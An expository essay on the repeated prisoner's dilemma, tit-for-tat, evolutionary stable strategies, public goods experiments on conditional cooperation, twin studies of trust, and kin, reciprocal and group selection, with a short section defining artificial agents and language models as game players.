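# Human cooperation and selfishness as an evolved mixture, and what tit-for-tat implies for designing cooperative artificial agents

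## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and how selection acts on strategies

People help strangers, punish cheats, favour their own group and free-ride when they can. Biologists, economists and philosophers have long asked how evolution, whether of genes or of customs, could have produced this mixture. They rely heavily on a handful of mathematical games, which are situations where each participant's result depends on everyone's choices. The most studied is the prisoner's dilemma, in which helping leaves the helper worse off, yet everyone does better if everyone helps. Tit-for-tat, a simple rule for playing it repeatedly with the same partner, became the standard example of cooperation through reciprocity. Computer scientists now have artificial agents play the same games, which raises the question of whether the findings about humans also apply to them.

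### One round

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied the theory of military strategy at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a version in which a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the first goes free and the second serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on firearms charges. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

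Staying silent is the cooperative move, since it helps the other at a cost to oneself, and to confess is to defect. With numbers in place of prison terms (higher is better), a player's payoffs are these:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

T is the temptation to defect, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection and S the sucker's payoff.

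If the other player cooperates, defecting scores 5 and cooperating scores 3. If the other player defects, defecting scores 1 and cooperating scores 0. Defection therefore dominates cooperation, meaning that it scores more whatever the other player does. If both defect, each scores 1, but each would have scored 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

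Any payoffs with T > R > P > S give this result. Theorists who study repeated play usually also require that 2R > T + S, and *Direct Reciprocity*, a textbook chapter that uses the same four numbers, includes both conditions in its definition of the dilemma. The second condition ensures that two players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other, which would give each player 5 and 0 alternately, an average of 2.5 a round.

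The players don't have to be selfish. The payoffs measure whatever a player wants, so two charities with different causes can both end up defecting, just as two thieves can.

### Many rounds

Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can discourage defection, because a partner can retaliate in later rounds. But this threat fails if both players know which round is the last. In a ten-round game, the tenth round is an ordinary one-round dilemma because no rounds follow it, so both players defect. In the ninth, both know that the tenth will bring defection whatever they do now, so they gain nothing by cooperating and defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This argument is called backward induction, and for perfectly rational players who know each other to be so, it leaves defection in every round as the only outcome.

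Real people do not follow this backward induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they play long games of fixed length much as they play games with no fixed end, except in the last few rounds. The induction also rests on the odd assumption that each player stays certain, even after eight rounds of unbroken cooperation, that the other is about to defect.

The usual way to remove the known ending is to let chance decide when the game stops. After each round, the game continues with probability w, called the continuation probability, and otherwise ends. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − w), which is two if w is 0.5 and ten if w is 0.9. Two players who always cooperate can expect 3/(1 − w) points each, or 30 when w is 0.9, compared with 10 each for two players who always defect. As w falls towards zero, the game shrinks to a single round, and as w rises towards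 one, expected later payoffs outweigh the gain from any single defection. w can also be treated as a discount on later payoffs, since the mathematics is the same. People sometimes use the continuation probability to explain why villagers are more courteous than city dwellers and why diners tip better near home.

An objection to this device goes back to Gregory Kavka in 1983. A shopkeeper and a customer may not know when they will last meet, but they surely know it will be within a thousand years. Any upper limit that both know restarts the unravelling, because they would defect in the last possible round, therefore also in the round before it, and so on. Strictly, a constant w escapes this only because it puts no limit on the length of the game, whereas any game between mortals has one. The better reply is that the induction is too demanding for the shopkeeper. To begin it, both parties would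 have to calculate the exact day on which the future stops being worth protecting, and each would have to be sure that the other had made the same calculation.

In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule for responding to earlier moves. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It became famous after winning the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments in the early 1980s. It is the simplest example of direct reciprocity, in which individuals help or refuse to help a partner depending on how that partner has treated them. Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if rational players think their partner might follow tit-for-tat, even a game with a known last round has equilibria in which they cooperate until near the end. The game also has uncooperative equilibria, so cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

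### Gifts and common pots

Much of the biological literature uses a simpler version, the donation game. Each player may give up an amount c to give the other a larger benefit b. Mutual cooperation then brings b − c each, mutual defection brings nothing, a lone defector gets b and a lone cooperator loses c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the four payoffs T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 0 and −1, which satisfies both conditions above. Defection always saves exactly c, whatever the other player does, whereas in the table of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. In the donation game, theorists can therefore describe how worthwhile cooperation is with a single ratio, b to c.

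Ordinary trade has the form of a prisoner's dilemma. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each must decide whether to hand theirs over. It doesn't help if one of them goes first. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer whose corn ripens first would have no reason to repay help he had already received. The other foresees this and offers none, so "both of us lose our harvests for want of mutual confidence and security."

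The public goods game extends the dilemma to larger groups. Suppose four players each have 10 coins, which they may keep or put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four. If all give, the pot of 40 becomes 80 and everyone leaves with 20, whereas if nobody gives, everyone leaves with 10. If three give and one does not, the pot of 30 becomes 60 and pays 15 to each, so the givers have 15 and the non-giver, called a free rider, has 25. A single giver among three free riders ends with 5. Players get back only half a coin for each coin they contribute, so each earns more by keeping their coins, whatever the others do.

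If n players share a pot multiplied by m, there is a dilemma when m is between 1 and n. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the range as 2 up to n times the endowment, but this cannot be right, because with four players and a multiplier of 5, each coin given would return 1.25 to the giver and there would be no dilemma.) For a fixed multiplier, the giver's return from each coin shrinks as the group grows.

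### Selection in place of reasoning

Animals do not carry out backward induction, and people seldom do. Evolutionary game theory keeps the payoff tables but does not assume that players reason about them. Each individual has a strategy, by inheritance or habit, and strategies that earn higher payoffs become more common. The model can describe genetic evolution, with payoffs measured in offspring, or cultural change in beliefs and norms, with payoffs measuring how readily others imitate a strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) makes explicit that the same equations apply to both.

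The simplest rule for such a process is that a strategy's share in the next generation equals its present share times its average payoff, divided by the average payoff of the whole population. Suppose half of a large population cooperates and half defects, they meet at random for one round, and the payoffs in the table are their only source of fitness. Cooperators average 1.5 (half the time 3, half the time 0), defectors average 3, and the population as a whole averages 2.25. The cooperators' share in the next generation is 0.5 × 1.5 / 2.25, or one third. It then falls to about 18 per cent, and then to about 6. The population's average payoff falls from 2.25 to 1.89 to 1.50, and eventually approaches 1, because selection favours strategies that earn more than the current average even when their spread lowers that average.

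This result depends on players meeting at random. If cooperators met only cooperators and defectors met only defectors, cooperators would earn 3 and defectors 1, and cooperation would spread. Most explanations of how cooperation evolved involve something that makes help go mainly to those who help.

In these models, how well a strategy does also depends on how common it and its rivals are, which biologists call frequency dependence. Ronald Fisher used the idea in 1930 to explain why so many species have about as many males as females. When one sex is rarer, parents who produce more of it have more grandchildren on average, so it becomes more common until the numbers even out. The Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed in 1973, applies the idea to fighting. Two animals contest a resource worth V. Hawks fight until one of them suffers an injury that reduces its payoff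 by C, doves retreat from hawks, and two doves share the resource. If V is 2 and C is 5, both strategies have an average payoff of 0.6 when 40 per cent of opponents play hawk. With more hawks than that, hawks do worse than doves, and with fewer they do better. Selection can therefore keep a population at a stable mixture of aggression and restraint.

Maynard Smith's name for a strategy that selection will keep in place is an evolutionarily stable strategy: once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. Write E(A, B) for what A earns against B. Then A is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy B, one of these holds:

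- E(A, A) > E(B, A), so that a newcomer does worse against the residents than they do against each other; or
- E(A, A) = E(B, A) and E(A, B) > E(B, B), so that the newcomer does equally well against the residents, but they do better against it than it does against its own kind.

Defection in the one-round dilemma meets the first clause, because a defector earns 1 against another defector, while a cooperator earns 0. Cooperation fails, because a lone defector among cooperators earns 5 while they earn 3. The second clause covers ties. In the Hawk-Dove example, suppose every animal plays hawk 40 per cent of the time. A newcomer that always plays hawk earns the same 0.6 against them as they do against each other. But when two such newcomers meet, they lose 1.5 each, while a resident that meets one loses 0.6 on average, so the newcomers soon fall behind if they start to spread.

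A stable strategy need not be good for anyone, as the one-round dilemma shows, and some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no stable strategy. Repeated games tend to have several equilibria. Permanent defection is a best reply to itself, and so is tit-for-tat when w is high enough, so equilibrium analysis cannot show which of them a population will reach. That depends on where the population starts and which other strategies are in it.

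### Two meanings of altruism

These models don't show what motivates an organism, though much popular writing has inferred motives from them. Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it lowers the actor's fitness, meaning roughly its expected number of offspring, and raises another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives sterile worker ants as an extreme case, because they leave no offspring and spend their lives caring for the queen's, presumably without intending anything by it. Psychological altruism, on the usual philosophical account, requires wanting someone else's well-being for its own sake and not as a means to one's own.

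Evolutionary altruism and psychological altruism can each occur without the other. Ants are altruists only in the evolutionary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives an argument from Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson for the reverse case. Natural selection may well have given parents a sincere, ultimate desire for their children's welfare. Such parents are psychological altruists, but their care is typically not altruistic in the evolutionary sense, because helping their offspring raises their own fitness.

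The biologist Michael Ghiselin was too hasty when he wrote, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed." Richard Dawkins's phrase "the selfish gene" can be misused in the same way. As Dawkins grants, it is a metaphor for the fact that genes that leave more copies become more common. The metaphor applies to any trait that natural selection favours, including parental love, so it doesn't directly show whether the parent is selfish.

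Some philosophers think the gap is narrower. Piccinini and Schulz argued in 2019 that the origin of a desire matters as well as its object. If someone came to care about others because caring brought rewards, Piccinini and Schulz still count that as altruism, but of a "non-classical" kind.

The biologist Robert Trivers called help that the recipient later repays "reciprocal altruism". But if the helper gains more from the repayment than it lost by helping, its lifetime fitness rises, so the behaviour is not altruistic in the biologist's sense. Similarly, a player who cooperates in a repeated game gives up some payoff in the current round but may earn the highest total payoff over the whole series.

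### Artificial players

An artificial agent is a computer program that takes in information about its situation and selects actions. A program that plays tit-for-tat is one of the simplest examples. Reinforcement learning trains such programs by giving their actions numerical rewards and adjusting the program so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, and then usually trained further to follow instructions.

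The 5 in the payoff table affects each kind of player differently. In a model of evolution, it determines how many copies a strategy leaves, and in reinforcement learning, it changes the program that earned it. For a language model given the rules of the game in a prompt, the 5 is only part of a description, and the model's response to it depends on its earlier training.

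## In what sense people are a mixture of cooperative and selfish

Selection can hold a population at a stable mixture of aggression and restraint, as in the Hawk-Dove game, but very different kinds of animals can produce the same mixture. Calling people a "hybrid" of cooperative and selfish is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean any of four things:

- The population contains different types of people, some of whom always cooperate while others always defect.
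- Each person randomises, cooperating with some fixed probability on every occasion.
- Each person follows a conditional rule, such as tit-for-tat, which leads them to cooperate in some circumstances and defect in others.
- Each person has conflicting motives, such as wanting money and wanting to be fair, and acts on whichever is stronger at the time.

More than one of these can be true at once. For example, a population might contain one type that always defects and another that follows a conditional rule.

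### Telling the mixtures apart

In a Hawk-Dove game with a prize worth 2 and an injury worth −4, two hawks that meet each have an even chance of either, so they average −1. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get 1 each. If a share p of opponents play hawk, playing hawk earns an average of −p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − 3p, and playing dove earns 1 − p. Both equal 0.5 when p is one half, so that is the stable mixture.

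The calculation is the same whether half the animals are lifelong hawks and the other half lifelong doves, or every animal in effect tosses a coin before each contest. In both cases a quarter of the contests are between two hawks, a quarter are between two doves, and half are mixed. To tell the two populations apart, an observer has to follow individuals from contest to contest. Over ten contests, a lifelong hawk plays hawk every time and a lifelong dove never does, while an animal that tosses a coin has only about a 1 in 500 chance of playing the same way all ten times.

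A conditional rule can also produce hawk moves half the time. Suppose every animal plays hawk when it holds the territory and dove when it is the intruder, and each is the holder in half of its contests. Then two animals never both play hawk, and every animal averages 1, twice the average in the other two populations. An experimenter can detect such a rule by changing the condition and watching whether the same animal changes its move.

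Biologists have tested this rule on speckled wood butterflies, whose males compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) describes an experiment in which a researcher netted the male holding a patch and released him once another male had arrived. The new holder won every time, as the rule predicts. But later field observations contradicted this, since males that left a patch temporarily usually won it back from the newcomer. In an outdoor cage, a male also fought longer if he had recently met females near the territory. Ownership by itself therefore seems to matter less than how much the male stands to gain.

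Conditional rules were also the main subject of Maynard Smith and Price's 1973 paper. Leimar and McNamara point out that the paper was mainly a computer simulation of five strategies, although biologists often credit it with the Hawk-Dove game. The paper's conclusion concerned "retaliator", an animal that makes harmless displays but fights back if its opponent starts to fight dangerously.

Conflicting motives are harder to detect, because an observer sees only what someone does. One way to detect them is to change the stakes while the partner's behaviour stays the same. Someone who always defects will keep defecting, and someone who follows tit-for-tat will keep copying their partner. Someone who weighs their own gain against their partner's loss should at some point switch between cooperating and defecting. A purely selfish person might also switch if their own gain changes, so changing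 only the partner's loss is a more informative test. The biologist E. O. Wilson was referring to conflicting motives when he described people as torn between selfish and altruistic impulses.

### Matching what others give

*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) reports the best-known attempt to sort people by how they cooperate, a public goods experiment at the University of Zurich. The 44 students, none of them in economics, played in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common pot, and each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. A contributor therefore lost 0.6 tokens on each token contributed, while the group as a whole gained 0.6.

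Each student made two decisions without knowing what the others had chosen. They first chose a single amount to give, then filled in a table stating how much they would give if the other three gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. Economists call this the strategy method because it records a person's whole plan. A die roll then picked one student in each group whose table would determine their contribution, while the other three gave the single amounts they had chosen. Every table entry could therefore affect what the students earned, which averaged about 21 dollars.

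Suppose the other three commit 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth has written that she will give 5 in that case. The pot then holds 23 tokens and pays 9.2 to each player, so she finishes with 24.2. If she had written 0, she would have finished with 27.2. A selfish player who understands the game should therefore write 0 in all 21 places.

Thirteen of the 44 did so, about 30 per cent, though the paper's abstract rounds this up to a third. Another 22, or half, were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Six students had "hump-shaped" tables, in which they roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less and less. One offered a single token whatever the others did, and the last two had no clear pattern.

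Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others gave on average. Only four matched the others exactly at every level, and 11.9 per cent of the entries in this group's tables were above the average they responded to. Fischbacher and colleagues call this conditional cooperation "with a self-serving bias".

The students played only once and knew it, so they could not have been matching others to build a reputation or earn repayment later. When the experimenters asked them to fill in a hypothetical table afterwards, their answers were almost identical to their earlier ones. This counts against the idea that people choose at random, although the students may have remembered what they had written.

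With 44 people, the margin of error on a share of one half is about 15 percentage points. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. Researchers had not all sorted people by the same criteria, so Thöni and Volk tightened the definitions and reclassified everyone. The original result largely held up. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but hardly anyone gave a substantial amount regardless of what others did.

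That last finding means that people can't be divided simply into unconditional givers and unconditional takers. The takers exist, but most people who cooperate do so conditionally. The proportions of the less common types also seem to vary by place. Herrmann and Thöni repeated the experiment in Russia in 2009. FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that they found a share of conditional cooperators similar to the Swiss one but a different distribution of the other types.

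### Why contributions decay

When groups play the public goods game for several rounds, contributions usually start well above zero and then fall, unless players can deter free riders, for example by punishing them. Fischbacher and colleagues proposed that conditional cooperation causes the fall.

One free rider can make contributions decline in a group where the other three people each give what the others gave on average in the previous round. If the three start by giving 10 tokens each, each of them sees two gifts of 10 and one of 0, and gives the average, 6.7, in the second round. Their gifts keep shrinking by a third each round, to 4.4, 3.0 and then 2.0 in the fifth. A group can also decline without any free riders. If all four people give 90 per cent of what the others gave on average in the previous round, contributions that start at 10 fall to 3.9 by the tenth round. Nobody in this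 model changes their attitude to cooperation. They give less because they apply the same rule while others' contributions fall.

The fall is often slower than in the example with a free rider. In *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a brain-stimulation experiment, a comparison group that received sham stimulation played ten rounds and guessed in each round what the others would give. Their average contribution fell from 4.93 to 3.14, and their average guess fell from 6.18 to 3.11. They first gave about four fifths of what they expected from others, and by the last round they gave almost exactly as much as they expected. In this group, contributions seem to have fallen more because people expected less from others than because they increasingly wanted to give less than others.

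People could also give less because they learn that giving reduces their earnings. A player who tries different amounts may notice that she earns more when she gives less, and cut her contributions without caring what anyone else does. Most experiments cannot separate this from conditional cooperation, because they show players both what others gave and what they earned. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) separated the two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 participants in Switzerland. It found that learning from payoffs explained the decline in contributions better than conditional cooperation did.

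### The confusion objection

If players have to learn over several rounds that giving costs them money, then some of them did not understand this at the start. This leads to an objection to the whole typology:

1. Some people wrongly believe that the amount that would earn them most depends on how much the others give.
2. Such people may write larger numbers in the table as the others' gifts rise, even if they want only money for themselves.
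3. So a rising table does not by itself show that someone wants to cooperate.

One way to test whether people give to help the other players is to replace those players with computers. Nobody benefits from a gift to a computer, so a person who still gives more when the computers give more cannot be doing so to help anyone else. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West used this test in 2016 and concluded that confusion explains much apparent cooperation.

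Wang and colleagues challenged that conclusion in 2024 with two experiments in which participants had to answer a quiz correctly before starting. By the researchers' own measure, only 2.5 per cent of participants in one experiment and 4 per cent in the other misunderstood the game afterwards. But *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) points out that 74 per cent in the second experiment still got the 2016 team's question wrong, and that participants still gave more when computers gave more.

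The gap between 4 and 74 per cent arises because the two questions were different. Wang and colleagues asked how much a player should give to earn the most if the others have given 30. The answer is nothing, and people can learn that from a quiz. The 2016 question was whether the amount that earns the most in a single round depends on what others give. The answer is no, but people may get it wrong if they think their own gift will influence the others' gifts in the same round. That belief would give even a selfish person a reason to contribute, and Strømland and colleagues regard it as a separate source of confusion.

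Wang and colleagues also found no significant link between this confusion and a person's type, but with 72 participants they could easily have missed one. Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström studied 2,042 people and found that about 40 per cent misunderstood the incentives even after passing a quiz, and that the mix of types differed between those who misunderstood and those who understood. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) add, in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, that Wang and colleagues credited their long quiz with reducing confusion but never compared it with a shorter one.

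Some replies to the objection are weaker than they look. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports that contributions were far from random, that only 2.8 per cent of participants said they did not fully understand the task, and that excluding these participants did not change the results. But people who share a mistaken belief would also make non-random choices, and people seldom know that they have misunderstood something.

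Fischbacher and colleagues have a better defence, since all 44 of their students answered ten control questions correctly. Students filling in the table also had less reason to believe that their gift would influence the others, because they were responding to gifts that were already fixed. Even so, the 13 students who wrote 0 throughout their tables gave 2 tokens on average when they had to commit a single amount. They might have hoped to encourage a conditional cooperator, but they would have lost tokens by doing so. An extra token raises the average of the three committed gifts by a third of a token, so a player who matches that average exactly adds a third of a token, and the giver gets back only about 0.53 for each token given. Some of these apparently selfish students either had not worked this out or were not wholly selfish.

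Confusion therefore probably inflates the number of conditional cooperators, but it is unclear by how much. People may also match a computer's gifts out of habit, so the computer test could overstate the effect of confusion.

### What people do in repeated prisoner's dilemmas

Experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma are less vulnerable to this objection because the game has only two moves and participants usually play many games against different partners, which gives them time to learn. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combined data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. The players knew the probability w of another round, which was zero in the few experiments with one-round games.

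The table shows their estimates of the percentage of players who cooperate in the first round of a game. The payoffs are equivalent to 4, 3, 1 and 0, which are the usual payoffs with the temptation to defect reduced from 5 to 4.

| | w = 0.105 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49 | 55 | 62 |
| Seventh game | 30 | 49 | 69 |
| Fifteenth game | 20 | 50 | 81 |

These figures are estimates from a statistical model that Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted to the data, not counts from one experiment, and fewer than half of the participants played as many as fifteen games. Still, experienced players clearly distinguish sharply between a game that will probably end at once and one that will probably go on, whereas beginners hardly do. This explains why some early experiments found that w made little difference. In 1978 Roth and Murnighan had people play a single game at each value of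 w, against a programmed opponent, and cooperation rose only from 19 to 36 per cent over the same range.

In theory, cooperation is worthwhile only if w is high enough. Suppose the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and your partner plays "grim", a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever. Cooperating throughout earns 3 a round, or 3/(1 − w) in total. Defecting earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Both come to 6 when w is 0.5, and cooperation earns more at any higher value. If you think your partner is equally likely to play grim or to always defect, playing grim is your best reply only when w is at least 0.6. Game theorists then call cooperation risk-dominant.

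People respond to these thresholds, but only roughly. By the seventh game, 14 per cent of players cooperated in the first round where w was too low for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium, compared with 49 per cent where it was high enough. The rate was 56 per cent where cooperation was risk-dominant, but it varied widely among those games. In three sets of them, all with w at 0.875, 86 per cent of players cooperated in the first set and only 35 and 30 per cent in the other two. Players lost much less by cooperating with a defector in the first set, so fear of being exploited probably explains part of the difference.

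Researchers usually have to infer strategies from moves, which is difficult because two tit-for-tat players behave exactly like two grim players as long as nobody defects. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) had people state their strategies in an experiment. Three simple strategies made up the majority: always defecting, tit-for-tat and grim. Their frequencies varied with the payoffs and with w.

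Two of these three strategies are conditional rules, and people who choose different ones behave as different types. But the number of people of each type depends heavily on the game. Cooperation among experienced players rose from 20 to 81 per cent as w increased, and it's unlikely that the experiments with longer games simply recruited that many more cooperative people. Many players must be willing to cooperate when the future is long enough and to defect when it is not.

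A selfish player would also cooperate in long games, so high cooperation in them is weak evidence that people care about their partners. One-round games are a better test. In the six sets of one-round games that Dal Bó and Fréchette included, between 5 and 42 per cent of players cooperated in their seventh game, after they had had some time to learn that defecting earns more.

### Twins and the inheritance of cooperation

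If people differ in how cooperative they are, some of the differences could be genetic. Researchers study this by comparing identical twins, who have virtually the same DNA, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. If identical twins are more alike in how cooperative they are than fraternal twins, and both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments, the extra resemblance is evidence of genetic influence. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that genetic differences account for.

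Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues (2008), in *Heritability of cooperative behavior in the trust game*, had twins in Sweden and the United States play a game with two roles. An investor decides how much money to send to a partner, the experimenter multiplies it, and the partner decides how much to send back. The amount sent measures trust, and the amount returned measures trustworthiness. The review *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms* gives these correlations between twins, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation:

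| | Identical twins | Fraternal twins |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust, United States** | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| **Trust, Sweden** | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| **Trustworthiness, United States** | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| **Trustworthiness, Sweden** | 0.29 | 0.18 |

Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on every measure. Cesarini and colleagues estimated the heritability of trust at 10 per cent in the American study and 20 per cent in the Swedish one, with wide ranges of uncertainty (4 to 21 per cent and 3 to 38 per cent). A common shortcut, doubling the difference between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations, gives 12 per cent for the United States and 48 per cent for Sweden. Such estimates depend heavily on the method when the correlations are small. Even identical twins resembled each other only weakly, so most of the variation comes from experiences the twins did not share or from measuring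 each person imprecisely, by a single decision.

Other twin studies disagree widely, partly because they measure different things. Wootton, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Genetic Etiology of Trust in Adolescents*, put the heritability of general trust at 57 per cent among more than 7,000 British adolescents. The participants reported their own trust instead of playing for money. Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma (2014), in *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust*, found almost no genetic influence in a twin sample of 1,012. In *Trust is heritable, whereas distrust is not*, female twins decided either how much of their own money to send to a partner or how much of the partner's money to take. Genes explained part of the differences in how much they sent but none of the differences in how much they took. Twins took similar amounts because of their shared upbringing.

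*Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* (Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues, 2015) comes closest to the Zurich experiment, since the twins in the study also stated how much they would give depending on how much others gave. Heritability was fairly small, but larger when the others had given more. Genes may therefore affect how strongly a person responds to generosity more than how much they give to strangers in general.

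None of these studies can show whether natural selection made people cooperative, because heritability concerns only differences between people. Nearly everyone has two hands for genetic reasons, but the heritability of the number of hands is close to zero, because most of the rare exceptions come from accidents. Similarly, a disposition to cooperate that evolved and spread to everyone would show no heritability.

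### Fixed types or conflicting motives

*Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* reports experiments with prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first and the other responds. Most second movers changed strategy when the payoffs changed, so someone classed as a conditional cooperator in one game may not be one in the next. Conditional cooperation was more common when defecting gained the second mover less, and when it hurt the first mover more.

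Selfishness can explain why people respond to their own gain, but not why they respond to the other person's loss. Random error might explain the latter if people choose inconsistently and the payoffs only affect how often they do so. In a second study, the researchers therefore estimated each participant's level of error and the weight they gave to the other player's payoff. Most participants gave it significantly positive weight, which is good evidence for conflicting motives. The belief that one can influence the other player is also less of a problem here than in the public goods game, because the second mover responds to a move the first has already made.

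The evidence is strongest for the view that people are conditional cooperators. This pattern appears in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in one-round games where nobody can repay a favour, and in public goods games, where confusion probably accounts for part of it. People also differ from one another. The Zurich experiment and its replications found a steady minority of free riders. But most people change strategy when the payoffs change, so the types are better understood as differences in how people weigh the same considerations. Someone who free-rides in one experiment might cooperate in another where cooperating costs less.

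People show little sign of randomising their choices, as a player with a mixed strategy in the hawk-dove game would. Their choices contain some error, but most of the variation depends on what others do, how long the game is likely to last and how much is at stake.

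## How genetic selection can favour both cooperation and selfishness

Cooperation can spread only if the benefits of helping go mostly to other cooperators, and biologists have three main explanations of how this could happen. Helpers may be related to those they help, meet the same partners again, or belong to groups that outgrow less cooperative ones. In each case, selection favours helping only under certain conditions, which leaves room for selfishness.

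*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) states these conditions using the donation game, with the cost c and the benefit b measured in offspring.

| Mechanism | Cooperation can evolve if | Where |
|---|---|---|
| **Kin selection** | r > c/b | r is the relatedness of helper and recipient |
| **Direct reciprocity** | w > c/b | w is the continuation probability |
| **Group selection** | b/c > 1 + n/m | n is the maximum group size and m the number of groups |

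The other two rules concern reputation and networks. If individuals interact only with their neighbours in a network, b/c must exceed the average number of neighbours for cooperation to spread, so cooperation spreads more easily when individuals have few neighbours.

### Helping relatives

In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton published the condition for kin selection, now called Hamilton's rule. Relatedness, in its simplest form, is the probability that the recipient has inherited the same copy of a gene as the helper from a common ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

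Suppose a gene leads an animal to give away food that would have let it raise one more offspring, and the recipient raises three more as a result. If the recipient is a sibling, it has an even chance of carrying the same gene, so the gain counts as 1.5 against a loss of 1 and the gene spreads. A cousin has only a one-in-eight chance of carrying it, so the gain counts as 0.375, and a gene for helping cousins under these conditions would die out. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which his genes would break even.

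Hamilton's rule therefore predicts generosity to some and indifference to others. It also predicts quarrels within families, because selection favours taking food from a sibling whenever the taker gains more than half of what the sibling loses.

### Helping those who will repay

Kin selection cannot explain help between unrelated individuals. In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), Robert Trivers proposed that such help can evolve if the recipient later returns it. His example was a drowning man who has a one in two chance of dying if nobody helps. A rescuer who jumps in runs a one in twenty risk that both will drown, and otherwise both survive. If the two never meet again, the rescuer gains nothing for taking the risk. But if they later swap places and the rescued man jumps in too, each has exchanged a one in two chance of dying for two risks of one in twenty, or about one in ten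 altogether.

According to Nowak's rule, reciprocity can work if w, the probability that the same two individuals will interact again, exceeds c/b, the cost of helping divided by the benefit to the recipient. Tit-for-tat can then resist invasion by permanent defectors. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, w must exceed one third, so pairs need to interact for just over one and a half rounds on average.

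Trivers expected selection to favour subtle cheating as well as ways of detecting it, because someone who returns slightly less help than they received may keep the relationship going and still come out ahead. He thought gratitude, guilt and moral indignation evolved to regulate reciprocal exchanges. On this account, selection produced both the temptation to cheat and the anger people feel when others do.

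### Selection within and between groups

Charles Darwin suggested the third explanation in 1871. High moral standards may give a man little or no advantage over others in his tribe, but a tribe with many such men would have an advantage over other tribes. Biologists call this multilevel selection, because selection acts both between individuals within groups and between groups.

Selection within groups can favour selfishness while selection between groups favours cooperation, as a simple calculation shows. Two groups have 100 members each, with 80 cooperators in the first and 20 in the second. Everyone starts with a fitness of 10 offspring. Each cooperator gives up 1 and creates a benefit of 5, which all 100 members of the group share equally. Everyone therefore receives 4 in the first group and 1 in the second.

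| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| **Fitness of a cooperator** | 13 | 10 |
| **Fitness of a defector** | 14 | 11 |
| **Offspring of all cooperators** | 1,040 | 200 |
| **Offspring of all defectors** | 280 | 880 |
| **Cooperators' share before** | 80% | 20% |
| **Cooperators' share after** | 78.8% | 18.5% |

Defectors do better in both groups, so the cooperators' share falls in both. Yet the cooperators' share of the whole population rises from 50 to 51.7 per cent (1,240 of the 2,400 offspring). The first group has more offspring than the second, which adds 3 percentage points to the cooperators' overall share, while their losses within the groups subtract 1.3.

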